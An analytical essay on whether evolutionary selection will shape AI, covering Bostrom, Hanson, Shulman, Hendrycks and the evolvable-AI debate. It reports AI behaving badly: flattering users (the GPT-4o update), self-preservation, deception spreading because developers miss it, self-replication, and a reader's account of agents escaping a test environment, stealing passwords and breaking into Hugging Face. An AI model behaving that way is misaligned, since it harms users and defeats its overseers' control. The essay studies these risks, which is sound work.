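Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, expected advanced life to eliminate nearly all copying errors, but he saw other sources of change. Minds that exchange parts could behave in ways that none of the parts would suggest. New abilities could combine unpredictably, and even a perfect copy could come to care only about spreading itself as it grew up or met new ideas. Preventing this might require a completely static society that banned experiments and self-improvement, which Bostrom didn't want. He also noted that some people alive today would gladly copy themselves as often as they could, so the starting population would already contain such variants.

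Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, and Remmelt Ellen, who learned the argument from him and has tried to make it clearer, go much further. They argue that no AI could ever check itself well enough. Their theory, called substrate needs convergence, concerns machines that can maintain themselves indefinitely without people. A substrate is the physical material that a mind runs on. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to a series of posts about the theory, concludes that the only way to be safe from such machines is not to build them.

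Will Petillo sets out the argument in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, without saying whether he accepts it:

1. No system can fully sense, model and control the world around it.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself will have effects that it can't foresee.
3. Some of its new parts will promote growth more than it intended.
4. Selection favours those parts over parts that serve the original goals.
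5. Holding them back takes more control than any system can have.
6. Parts that serve their own needs gradually replace the others.
7. Machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.

On this argument, a superintelligence would eventually destroy all biological life as a side effect, whatever goals it started with. The population consists of pieces of hardware and code, not separate AIs, so even an AI without rivals would evolve from within. Petillo compares this to cancer. The immune system suppresses most cells that start to grow out of control, but a few resist it and kill the body.

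Critics and defenders agree that the fifth step is the crux. Petillo supports it by comparing a gas with three bodies orbiting one another. The movements of the atoms in a gas average out, so its pressure is easy to predict. With three orbiting bodies, even the smallest measurement error grows until the forecast is useless. If the world is more like the three bodies, an AI can't predict the effects of its own changes.

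But control doesn't always need long-range prediction. Engineers can't forecast a spacecraft's path perfectly, but they still get it to Saturn by measuring where it is and correcting its course. One commenter similarly argued that some errors are inevitable, but people run complicated systems with very low failure rates by keeping backups and not pushing the systems to their limits, and that a superintelligence should be better at this than people are.

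Defenders replied that most of these systems keep a fixed design, while a self-modifying machine keeps changing its code and hardware. People also depend on the living world and have a reason to notice when they damage it, whereas a machine could poison the air without harming itself. One defender pointed to the door that came off a Boeing airliner in flight after two crashes had led to tighter controls. Controls tend to fail where nobody thought to look, and this is the best point in the argument's favour, because course correction works only on quantities that someone measures. However, it shows only that control can fail, while the fifth step of the argument requires that control must fail.

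When a reader asked for the proof of that step, Petillo, who was defending the argument, gave an informal summary and asked for patience. Another reader objected that anything possible will happen in infinite time, so what matters is whether it happens before the universe runs down. Petillo replied that the argument doesn't assume such long periods, but his summary gives no rate, and without one nobody can tell whether the process would take a century or longer than the Sun will last.

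Some of the other steps are also weak. Under the Price equation, selection favours a part only if its behaviour leads to more parts like it. A chip that draws extra power doesn't cause a factory to make more chips with the same fault. Code that can copy itself is a better candidate, but code is also the easiest part for an AI to check. Chip factories already operate on the same planet as people, even though they use temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person. Such incompatible needs become deadly only if the machines keep expanding, which is what the argument is supposed to prove.

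Commenters on Ellen's earlier post, *The Control Problem*, raised further objections. One thought the argument showed at most that control was unsolvable in practice, and cited India's Hindus, who have refused for many generations to eat cows although they could. Ellen answered that comparisons with human societies leave out what is different about self-sufficient machines. The same commenter suggested that machines could leave the Earth and expand elsewhere. Ellen replied that some would stay, since staying takes fewer resources, and that even a few more decades with those machines would be enough to end human civilisation. Another commenter wanted to leave the problem to the first aligned AI, which they thought would be better than people at keeping its successors aligned. Ellen doubted that any AI could track all the side effects of its own parts.

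If Landry and Ellen are right, a superintelligence that cared about people could presumably reach the same conclusion. A commenter compared such an AI to a villager who learns that a werewolf's bite will make him kill everyone he loves at the next full moon, and who would rather die first. A defender objected that the AI might also have other goals and might not give them up. The objection is fair, but an AI with any concern for people could also take less drastic steps, such as changing itself more slowly or keeping its factories simple.

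### Bostrom's two dystopias

Bostrom wanted to challenge the comfortable belief that evolution tends towards better things because it has produced minds, art and science. The record looks encouraging partly because only survivors can observe it. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, observers on the rest would still see an unbroken history of progress. Even if progress so far was not luck, evolution could still turn in a bad direction. He described two ways this might happen without any loss of complexity or intelligence.

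In one scenario, people copy their minds into computers as emulations, and minds can be separated into modules. Competitive emulations rent a better module for arithmetic instead of doing it themselves, then rent modules to handle language and finally to make their personal decisions. Emulations that prefer to do their own thinking lose out to cheaper competitors. The result may be a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious, so nobody benefits.

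In the other scenario, the workers remain conscious, but humour, love, sport and music have disappeared. These things helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but in future the fittest way to live may be constant drudgery to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

These scenarios seem remote partly because people today don't try to leave as many descendants as they can. Very few men donate sperm as often as possible, for example. People also take many years to grow up, so the economy has grown faster than the population. An emulation could copy itself immediately, and its copy would already be an adult. If the number of emulations doubled every day, one would become a billion in a month. No economy could keep up, and incomes would fall until most emulations could barely afford to run.

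Bostrom doubted that play and art would survive as ways of showing off, like a peacock's tail. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which emulations don't need to reproduce, and having an auditor inspect a mind directly takes fewer resources than a display. Some displays are also worthless in themselves, such as the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth.

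### Why Bostrom thought only a singleton could help

Bostrom calls agents that value such activities eudaemonic, as opposed to agents that only maximise their fitness. The eudaemonic agents could lose everything, or keep what they have while others take the rest of the universe. He regards both outcomes as disasters, the second because nearly all of the resources that could have supported good lives would go to agents that had no use for such lives.

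Bostrom didn't think anyone could prevent fitness-maximisers from arising, so he proposed changing what counts as fit. A society could tax outsourcing and subsidise complete minds, so that outsourcing would continue only for the tasks where it gains the most. The society wouldn't need to get rid of all non-eudaemonic agents. Robots without feelings could be very useful, as long as they didn't take over the places where eudaemonic agents live.

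He gave three reasons why a free market wouldn't do this by itself. First, fitness-maximisers might change the law in their favour or steal, and nobody owns the rest of the universe yet. Second, the eudaemonic agents' values might drift. Third, a future with good lives in it is a public good, so each agent has a reason to let the others provide it.

A single country could adopt such taxes, but it would then produce less than countries that didn't. Selection would then act between countries, and the kinder ones would either get smaller or drop their policies. They might drop them early if they expected this. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton, which has no outside competitors, could change the outcome.

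He also considered a general war over resources. Eudaemonic agents wouldn't all be on one side, and some might join the winning alliance. If agents could prove that their commitments were permanent, perhaps by letting others scan their minds, the eudaemonic agents in that alliance would remain safe. But an alliance that could guarantee this would be a singleton, formed through a destructive war.

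Bostrom uses "singleton" broadly, to include a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that enforces itself. This makes his claim partly true by definition, since almost any arrangement that reliably controlled evolution everywhere would count as a singleton. The claim also depends on flourishing making minds less productive. If happy and curious minds were the most productive, selection would already favor them. A country that others couldn't successfully attack could also survive while being less productive, although it would still lose the race for unclaimed resources. Bostrom didn't claim to know that either dystopia was likely.

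### Colonists at the frontier

The race for unclaimed resources comes from Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). Hanson imagined colonists who settle around a star, build new ships and send them to more distant stars. If nobody can enforce ownership of empty star systems, the colonists at the front will be those whose way of life gives them the highest average speed over many hops. If one group averages 50% of the speed of light and another 49%, after 100,000 years the slower group will be 1,000 light years behind and will find every star on its way already occupied.

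This result doesn't require any colonist to want it, because the fastest colonists reach the frontier first, whatever mixture of aims the colonists set out with. Hanson used this selection effect to predict how long colonists would stay at each star, how many ships they would launch and how fast the ships would fly. At worst, they would use nearly all the resources they found to go faster, leaving little for anyone to live on.

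In the model, colonization takes many generations because each hop is short. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts it with a model in which ships cross very long distances. Colonization then takes only a few generations, and competition among the colonists might lead to different strategies.

Colonists who value flourishing can also postpone it, racing as hard as anyone else until they have claimed their stars and living well afterwards. Selection at the frontier acts on speed, so it doesn't favor colonists who care only about speed over these patient ones. Bostrom's eudaemonic agents could use the same strategy against their competitors on Earth. They would lose only time and whatever the race consumed.

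For this to work, the colonists have to keep a goal for perhaps millions of years without acting on it. Faithful copying therefore matters even though it can't end competition, because it lets agents compete without becoming what the competition rewards. If copying is unreliable, the plan to stop racing is likely to disappear, because it brings no advantage during the race.

Hanson (2008) didn't think such a race was inevitable. He argued that our descendants' behaviour will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period. Genes cooperate within a body and creatures within a tribe, but the living world has almost no coordination at larger scales, which is why biologists can predict so much from selection alone.

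### One AI or many

The number of competitors also depends on how AI develops. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky still expected a self-improving AI to leave every rival behind. One of his examples was human evolution, in which fairly small changes to an ape's brain had let one species take over the planet. Hanson expected progress to come from many separate innovations, which projects would sell to or copy from one another. Farming and industry had each made the economy grow far faster without any single farm or factory taking over the world.

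If Yudkowsky is right, the leading AI can become a singleton before selection has time to change anything. If Hanson is right, there will be many comparable AIs or emulations from the start, and the ones that spread fastest will determine the conditions for the rest. Whether a good design survives would then depend on laws, property rights and alliances as well as on the design.

So far AI has developed more as Hanson expected, with several companies releasing systems of similar ability and learning from one another's methods. But Yudkowsky's prediction was about an AI that has taken over the work of redesigning itself, so the present competition doesn't settle which of them is right.

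### Emulations that act as one

A singleton could also grow out of a competitive population. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that competition would favour groups of emulations whose members are willing to die for the group's shared aims. He called these groups superorganisms, a term also used for ant colonies.

A superorganism's main advantage is that it can delete its member emulations freely. It could save an emulation at its most rested and alert, start a copy for each short task and delete the copy when the task is done. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity several times over. The superorganism could also teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. Its members would consent to deletion, whereas an emulation that cared about its own survival would try to escape. Some people already hold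 views that would make consenting easier. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a machine that destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere.

Regular deletion also solves the problem that Bostrom saw in faithful copying, which is that a perfect copy can still change its mind as it learns. If a group replaces every copy with the same saved version after a short time, no copy has a chance to change its mind. But the copies then learn very little, unless the group saves a new version after training and tests its loyalty again.

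Such a group could staff an entire army, police force and civil service with copies it trusts. Two rival powers could also enforce a treaty with joint teams of inspectors, made up of copies from each side. Any inspector could raise the alarm, and the powers would regularly reset the teams so that they couldn't take secrets back to their own side. The powers could extend this arrangement to the whole world by adding more members. Shulman therefore thought emulations would make a singleton easier to achieve than people might expect.

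They would also make war more tempting. Suppose that one power can destroy another with a surprise attack, but will lose 90% of its own inhabitants in the retaliation. That would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism might accept those losses because it can replace its dead from saved copies once it has built new computers.

### The dangers of a singleton

The methods that could prevent ruinous competition could also make a tyranny permanent. Shulman imagined one loyal official for every resident, who could enforce either a liberal constitution or a totalitarian state equally well. Past tyrannies have ended when rulers died, officials changed sides or other countries defeated them. A singleton staffed by resettable copies would be safe from all three. Bostrom also acknowledged this danger, and treated which policies to support now as a separate question from his argument.

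A singleton also makes mistakes harder to correct. If one of many powers gives its AIs bad goals, the others can see the results and avoid the same mistake. A singleton's mistake applies everywhere, and the power it uses to prevent challenges can also stop others from correcting the mistake.

Competition may also change the competitors before a singleton forms. Shulman feared that emulations might have quite inhuman values by the time they coordinated, and a singleton would then protect those values from further change. He suggested choosing and testing the earliest emulations carefully, so that whatever developed from them would start with values closer to human ones. If colonists have already scattered through space, it may be too late to form a singleton at all.

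Bostrom hoped that a singleton could be minimal, enforcing a few basic laws and otherwise leaving its inhabitants alone. That would be much less oppressive than Shulman's official for every resident. But the singleton would still need enough power to defeat every possible challenger, and nobody outside could stop it from using that power for something else. Shulman's joint inspection teams offer some protection because several parties would share control of enforcement, but only as long as those parties disagree enough to watch one another.

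## Whether competition among developers would produce selfish AI

No singleton exists. Several companies and governments compete to build AI, and thousands of other organisations decide which systems to buy, copy or adapt. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this competition is a form of natural selection and will probably favour AIs that spread at people's expense.

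### Hendrycks's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.
2. Competition weakens people's control over which AIs spread.
3. Natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour.
4. The most influential AIs will therefore tend to be selfish.

Hendrycks supports the first premise much as the textbook summary *Evolutionary Pressures* does. He also argues that there will be many different AIs because companies, armies and individuals want different things. He adds that even a model trained from scratch resembles earlier ones if it reuses their architecture and data.

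The second premise is about the people who are supposed to be choosing. A company that starts using an AI will check its work carefully at first. After months without an error, the company will save money by no longer checking. Later it will give the AI vaguer instructions, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. A company that refuses will fall behind its rivals. Hendrycks thinks competition has already made AI less safe in some ways. Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect, while AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, is stronger but much harder to understand. Language models have abilities that their developers discover only after release.

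Hendrycks calls an AI's behaviour "selfish" if it spreads the AI's own information at others' expense, whatever the AI intends. He compares it to male lions killing cubs fathered by rivals so that the mothers will mate again sooner. An AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything that an AI with the rule "never break the law" can, and more, so it will generally do better. Similarly, an AI that has become part of a company's daily operations is more likely to survive a round of cuts than one the company can easily switch off, even if it never tried to protect itself.

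This definition is very broad. Hendrycks writes that an AI which automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. The power loom also put people out of work, so it would count as selfish by the same standard. AIs could be "selfish" in his sense without resisting anyone's control, so the more alarming claim, that they will deceive people, seek power and refuse to be switched off, needs separate support.

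### Why kinship and reciprocity might not protect people

Natural selection sometimes favours generosity. Vampire bats feed neighbours that have gone hungry, for example, and people often help strangers. Hendrycks considers several mechanisms that might explain such behaviour and argues that they would lead AIs to help one another rather than humans.

Reciprocity means that an animal helps another that is likely to return the favour or spread word of the helper's good character. This works only while each side has something to offer. People rarely exchange favours with ravens, and a much more capable AI might have as little use for people. Hall's hope that AIs would keep trading with us has the same problem.

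Kin selection favours helping a relative if relatedness is greater than the helper's loss divided by the relative's gain. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so the gain must be more than twice the loss. (Hendrycks states this rule the wrong way round, but his conclusion doesn't depend on the mistake.) An AI has no such relationship with people. We are more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that kinship has done little to protect cows from us. Two copies of the same model, however, would be as closely related as possible, so kin selection would favour AIs that help their own copies.

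Cooperative groups may also beat uncooperative ones. But a group of AIs and people would have to beat groups of only AIs, and Hendrycks doubts that people would contribute enough for that. Groups that are kind to their own members can also be vicious to outsiders, as groups of chimpanzees are.

Hendrycks also considers whether AIs might become more moral as they become more intelligent. This would protect us only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs act on them. An AI that concluded it should maximise total pleasure, for example, might replace people with digital minds that use less space and energy.

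All these arguments are about AIs that no longer depend on people. As long as people decide which AIs to copy, an AI spreads by serving them, and it benefits from this even without kinship or friendship. The case for selfish AI therefore depends mainly on the second premise.

Hendrycks proposes several remedies but doesn't think any would be enough alone. Developers could reward better behaviour in training, though rewards can backfire. He tells of a dog in Paris that got a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine and then began pushing children in. An AI could also consult a simulated "moral parliament", in which each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. If utilitarians had 40% of the seats and followers of Kant had 30%, they might agree to spare humanity and make people's lives go well. Developers could compare an AI's statements with its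 internal beliefs, although an AI that had deceived itself would pass that test. Hendrycks also suggests regulation, giving AIs something like a conscience, inspecting their plans, and forming coalitions of AIs against those that misbehave.

### How Darwinian AI development is

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but think this tells us very little. They start from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations along several dimensions instead of dividing them into Darwinian and non-Darwinian. These include how accurately the population copies itself, whether small changes have small effects on fitness, and how far success depends on an individual's own qualities. Boudry and Friederich also consider where inherited traits come from and whether anyone directs the process. AI development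 looks quite different from a textbook case:

| Dimension | Textbook Darwinian case | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Very accurate, with occasional errors | Exact for a file, much looser for a new model |
| Variation | Mostly small and random | Often large and deliberate |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many earlier models, including competitors' |
| Reasons for success | The individual's own qualities | The model's qualities, but also its maker's money and customers |
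| Choice of what to copy | Nobody chooses | Developers, buyers and regulators choose |

They consider the last difference the most important. Domestication depends on people controlling reproduction, so house cats are only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates. AI is fully domesticated by this standard, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild.

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. In the first premise it means only that Lewontin's conditions hold, as they also do in dog breeding. But people have bred many dogs to be gentle and obedient, and kill or refuse to breed from those that attack people. So if "natural selection" includes breeding, it often favours the opposite of selfishness. The third premise is much more plausible for blind selection, where nobody chooses, but Hendrycks hasn't shown that AI development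 is blind. Hendrycks says in an appendix that biologists attach little theoretical importance to the distinction between blind selection and breeding. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect whether Lewontin's conditions hold, but argue that it matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread.

They don't claim that domesticated AI is safe. People have bred dogs for fighting, and an army might select the most lethal AI weapons, which would be dangerous because their makers wanted them to be.

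*The Resource Frame*, an AI Prospects article by Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, makes a different objection to the first premise. An animal has to stay alive to reproduce, so every part of its mind evolved to serve survival. AI training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors, while researchers keep the architectures, data and training procedures that give good results. None of this requires any particular system to survive. Even a failed intermediate version helps, because its errors show which way to adjust the parameters, whereas an animal that dies young passes nothing on. What people call "an AI" may also be dozens of models that work together on a task for a few minutes and then stop.

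Drexler is right that training doesn't reward a system for lasting. But selection can also act on the methods that produce systems, much as it acts on the genes of salmon that die soon after spawning. If a training method produces assistants that customers like, developers will use it again, and assistants made that way will become more common, even though none of them lasts long. This fits Hendrycks's point that AI traits can persist without anything like biological reproduction. It also changes what selection would favour, because a training method spreads by producing models that developers and customers want.

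Drexler also argues that pessimists must show that all sufficiently capable AIs become dangerous agents, while he only has to show that some capable designs stay under control. In one such design, AIs draw up several plans, people choose between them, and other AIs carry out narrow parts of the chosen plan. This is a good answer to the view that intelligence always leads to a struggle for power, but a weaker one to Hendrycks, who asks which designs will become common. A company that lets people make every important decision may be slower than one that doesn't.

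### What people choose

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) asked why Hendrycks offered no formal model, since evolutionary biology and economics are full of them and Hendrycks had put the chance of doom above 80%. Cowen said such a model should include two things. First, people will copy and recommend AIs that please them, at least in the early days, and few people look for ruthless employees. Second, people can give AIs contracts like those that motivate employees to work well unsupervised. If the AIs do no work, people will stop investing in them.

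Both points are reasons to doubt that AI would quickly become selfish. But an employer who wouldn't want a ruthless assistant might still want one that is ruthless with competitors, and Cowen allows that it depends on the context. People also have to judge what kind of AI they are getting. Hendrycks points out that training rewards an AI for saying what people *think* is true, so it rewards the AI for agreeing with them even when they are wrong.

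A very simple model shows when misleading AIs would spread. Suppose that they attract 20% more users than honest ones, and that developers detect and withdraw a fraction *p* of them in each generation. Their fitness relative to honest AIs is then:

w = 1.2 × (1 − p)

They spread if w is greater than 1, which means that developers catch fewer than one in six. Suppose there are two kinds, clumsy and subtle. Developers catch half of the clumsy ones, which have a fitness of 0.6 and soon disappear. Developers catch only 5% of the subtle ones, which have a fitness of 1.14. If the subtle kind starts as 1% of the population and copies itself perfectly, it will make up half after about 35 generations. That would give developers decades to improve detection if a generation lasted a year, but only about eight months if it lasted a week.

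Boudry and Friederich consider a similar objection, that an intelligent AI could work out what its makers want and pretend to have it. They reply that an AI with a reason to pretend must already be selfish, so the objection is circular. This is a good reply if the AI has to intend to deceive people. In the model above, however, no AI intends anything, and subtle ones spread because developers miss them. Boudry and Friederich add that deception could evolve by natural selection only if it built up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and that nobody has given a convincing reason to expect this. The model doesn't provide one either, since it only shows how poor detection would have to be for subtle AIs to spread.

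Boudry and Friederich also doubt that competition always makes technology less safe. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed its poor security. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, although critics had expected competition to erode its standards. But strict regulation accounts for much of the improvement in both industries, and their accidents are hard to hide, whereas someone misled by an AI may never find out. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention two reasons why AI may be harder to regulate. It has far more uses than a reactor, so it can fail in far more ways, and its makers don't fully understand how it works. They don't think either problem would favour selfish AI in particular.

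Drexler expects selection to favour AIs that please people, and he regards that as the main danger. Social media companies chose systems that held people's attention, and the results included addiction and political division, even though nothing in those systems was trying to survive. He worries that AIs chosen for their appeal could similarly weaken people's judgement and abilities while doing what their makers selected them to do.

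Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make another selection argument in *AI Survival Stories*. They list four ways humanity might survive. AI might never become extremely powerful, people might ban the research, powerful AIs might have goals that give them no reason to destroy us, or people might reliably detect and disable AIs that do have a reason to. Against the third possibility, they argue that developers will build AI workers that serve some people over others, which will lead to conflict with humans. Even if some AIs were indifferent to humanity, they argue, there would be strong selection pressure to design others that were not, presumably because an indifferent AI is of little use to anyone.

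Rory Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, accepts that such pressure is likely but denies that it is bad news, because it would be bad only if AIs that are *not* indifferent to people go on to destroy them. He thinks the incentives to build AIs with no wish to destroy humanity are probably much stronger. He adds that countries also favour some people over others and often come into conflict, but we don't usually conclude that they will wipe out humanity. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they are considering thousands of years, over which countries could cause a catastrophe on that scale. They also doubt that people could deter AIs much more powerful than themselves.

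Svarc is right that the selection argument isn't enough by itself, since competition could lead to a good outcome if buyers demand AIs that care about people. But buyers mostly pay for what an AI does for them. They have less reason to pay for kindness to strangers, and they can't choose an AI for good intentions they can't detect. Selection by buyers would therefore protect their own interests much better than other people's.

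### The dispute over evolvable AI

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in PNAS. Their definition, quoted by the sceptics' blog The NESS (2026), covers AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. The abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, mentions searches that evolve prompts and models, systems that reward themselves and agents that deploy themselves. The three researchers think such systems could cause a major transition in evolution, a change on the scale of the first cells or the first many-celled organisms. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts seven or eight such transitions in nearly four billion years.

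They distinguish between a breeder scenario, in which people choose what to copy, and an ecosystem scenario, in which AIs copy themselves and compete without supervision. Computer scientists have studied ecosystem scenarios in closed environments. In a simulation called Tierra, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites have evolved among these programs, as have parasites of those parasites.

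Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that even the breeder scenario is dangerous, because people will select AIs for intelligence, which helps an AI to deceive people and escape. Breeding animals for milk or fur colour hasn't made them harder to control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that a dangerous AI need not be cleverer than we are. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates the behaviour of mammals without any intelligence.

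Boudry answered in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to escape. The paper's example is chess computers, which programmers have spent decades making stronger without making them harder to control. The example is too easy because a chess program can only choose moves, whereas an AI agent can send messages, write code and use other computers. Greater intelligence still wouldn't give an agent a motive to escape, but it would make escape easier if the agent had one for another reason, such as a task it couldn't finish if switched off.

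They also disagree about what happens when many people do the selecting. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Even if the original company selects for obedience, social media platforms may select for engagement, and criminals for skill in attack. Boudry replied that farmers and dog owners never had a central breeding programme either. When many breeders want different things, AIs are less likely to converge on any one type, including the selfish type.

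That is a reasonable prediction about the average AI, but it is less reassuring about the worst one. A careless owner who breeds a vicious dog produces only a few more like it, whereas a program that copies itself can become common even if only one person releases it, as the nanobot with a broken brake could in Bostrom's example.

PNAS published a short version of Boudry's response in July. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued that breeders of complex AIs can judge them only by their behaviour, and so may miss a rare but catastrophic fault. The arithmetic supports them. If a million varied tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be about three in a million (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a model that handles a billion requests a day might fail 3,000 times a day. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answered that people bred dogs by their behaviour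 for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. This shows that people can shape what they don't understand, but a dog with a rare fault can do far less damage than a widely used AI.

Boudry also denied that today's language models deceive people in the biological sense. A moth whose wings mimic something else leaves more copies of its genes if the trick works. A model gains no such benefit from deceiving a user, so he regards its lies as imitations of human writing, like a declaration of love from a chatbot. This may be true of a single conversation. But if customers return to a model that misleads them pleasantly, and its developer trains the next model to be similar, the misleading behaviour contributes to its own spread, though nobody has measured how often this happens.

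### AIs that reproduce without supervision

Both sides agree that the result could be very dangerous if AIs began copying themselves without human control and passing on their differences. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral", and they accept Hendrycks's conclusion for AIs that compete in this way over many generations. Boudry also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, although he objects to the precautionary principle that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry use to support it. He argues that people who follow this principle weigh the dangers of a new technology but not the harm of doing without it, and he blames the principle for delays to nuclear power and vaccines.

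Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want central human control over the reproduction of AI, and say it has to be complete. Partial control could make matters worse, because the AIs that evade it would be the ones that leave copies. Antibiotics have produced resistant bacteria in the same way. They also warn that AIs could evolve faster than living things, since AIs can pass on what they learn and improve their own designs without waiting for lucky mutations. Complete control will be difficult because people all over the world already have copies of open-weight models.

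Boudry thinks some AIs will probably go feral eventually, by accident or on purpose. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins for good, and he wants obedient AIs to hunt the feral ones. He points out that parasites rarely kill off their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey. A reader added that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because people shaped their ancestors. AIs that escape might similarly stay fairly docile at first.

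These comparisons suggest that extinction is not the most likely result, but enormous harm is still possible. Smallpox never threatened to wipe out humanity, yet it killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century. Boudry also notes, as an exception to his rule, that humans drove many large animals to extinction because we were far more intelligent than they were. He expects feral AIs to face well-behaved AIs of similar ability, so his optimism depends on the well-behaved ones staying loyal and numerous.

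Feral AIs might not evolve blindly for long. Boudry and Friederich suggest that intelligent AIs would have no reason to leave their development to chance and would plan it, as people now plan how their crops develop. They may be right, but an AI that designs its successors could still design ones that spread at our expense. Planning makes selfishness less likely only if the AI doing the planning has some reason to avoid selfishness.

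### What people copy now, and who decides

The ways of copying an AI differ in who decides as well as in how closely the copy resembles the original:

| What someone copies | Resemblance to the original | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| The weights of a finished model | Exact | Its developer, or anyone who can download it |
| The weights, followed by further training | Close, except where the training changes it | Companies, researchers and hobbyists |
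| The model's answers, as training material for another model | Partial, mostly in skills and manner | The other model's developer |
| Prompts, memories and tools | Exact as text, but the effect depends on the model | Users, and sometimes the agent itself |

Further training of an existing model comes closest to Darwinian inheritance. In *Darwin's LLMs*, bturtel measures a model's success by its downloads from Hugging Face, a website where people share models. The most popular models have millions of downloads and the least popular have none, so people copy some models far more often than others. But people choose models for their size, speed and test scores, so the figures are evidence of domestication rather than blind selection.

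Users' approval sometimes favours the wrong trait. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and people who tried the new version before its release had liked it. After public complaints, OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The episode supports both Drexler's fear that people will select AIs that please them and Boudry's view that developers correct what they notice. However, the flattery was obvious, and OpenAI might have left a milder form in place.

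Hendrycks predicted that people who rely on AIs for company would resist switching them off. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a friend. Their protests led OpenAI to restore paying customers' access to the old model within days, and it stayed in ChatGPT until the following February. The users' attachment may have done more to preserve GPT-4o's warm manner than the model itself, because OpenAI also responded to the complaints by making GPT-5 warmer. Developers' choices can therefore spread a trait even if the model that first had it is retired.

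There is also evidence that developers can select against self-preservation. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Google's Gemini 4 Argon showed far less of it than the older Gemini 3.1 Pro. Boudry cites the writer Will Rinehart, who points to models' rising scores on alignment tests as evidence that competition has pushed companies towards better alignment. But scores would also rise if models were getting better at recognising tests.

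All of this selection still depends on people. The evidence that it might happen without them comes mainly from tests of self-replication. In 2025 Xudong Pan and colleagues found that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves without human help. Müller and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which models broke into computers through security flaws and copied themselves there. They describe these abilities as a possible cause of uncontrolled evolution, not a result of it.

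A reader of Boudry's second essay thought that a recent incident had already blurred the line between domesticated and feral AI. The reader said that agents running on OpenAI's models had escaped from a closed test environment, stolen passwords and broken into Hugging Face, moving between public services over a weekend with no human involved. If so, people lost control of those agents for a time. But for the agents to evolve, some would also have had to leave more lasting copies than others and pass on the traits that made the difference, and the reader described neither.

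Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking AI systems for five properties that together would let them evolve:

- They can create new copies or instances of themselves.
- Their prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- Something changes these inherited parts, such as further training or self-modification.
- Something selects among the versions, such as test scores, sales or success at avoiding detection.
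- They can act on the outside world, for example through web browsers or rented computers.

Many agents already have the last four properties. Shweta Rana and Harpreet Singh mention one that rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory while it works. In ordinary use, people or their software still start and stop the copies, so the first property most needs watching. Rana and Singh would ban agents from renting cloud computers or deploying themselves without supervision. They would also make developers record the ancestry of prompts, memories and merged models, so that an inspector could trace where a harmful trait came from and which other systems had inherited it.

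## A mathematical model of AIs that design their successors

Cowen had criticized Hendrycks for arguing without a formal model. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, offers one for the case in which AIs design their successors and people decide how much computing power each design gets. Harris starts from the standard mathematics of biological evolution and replaces the parts that don't fit AI.

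### From random mutation to design

The standard model has a fixed list of genotypes. Each one reproduces at a certain rate, called its fitness, and its offspring sometimes mutate into another genotype. The geneticist R. A. Fisher showed in 1930 that average fitness never falls without mutation. Suppose half of a population has fitness 1 and half has fitness 3, for an average of 2. In the next generation, the fitter type makes up three-quarters of the population, and the average rises to 2.5.

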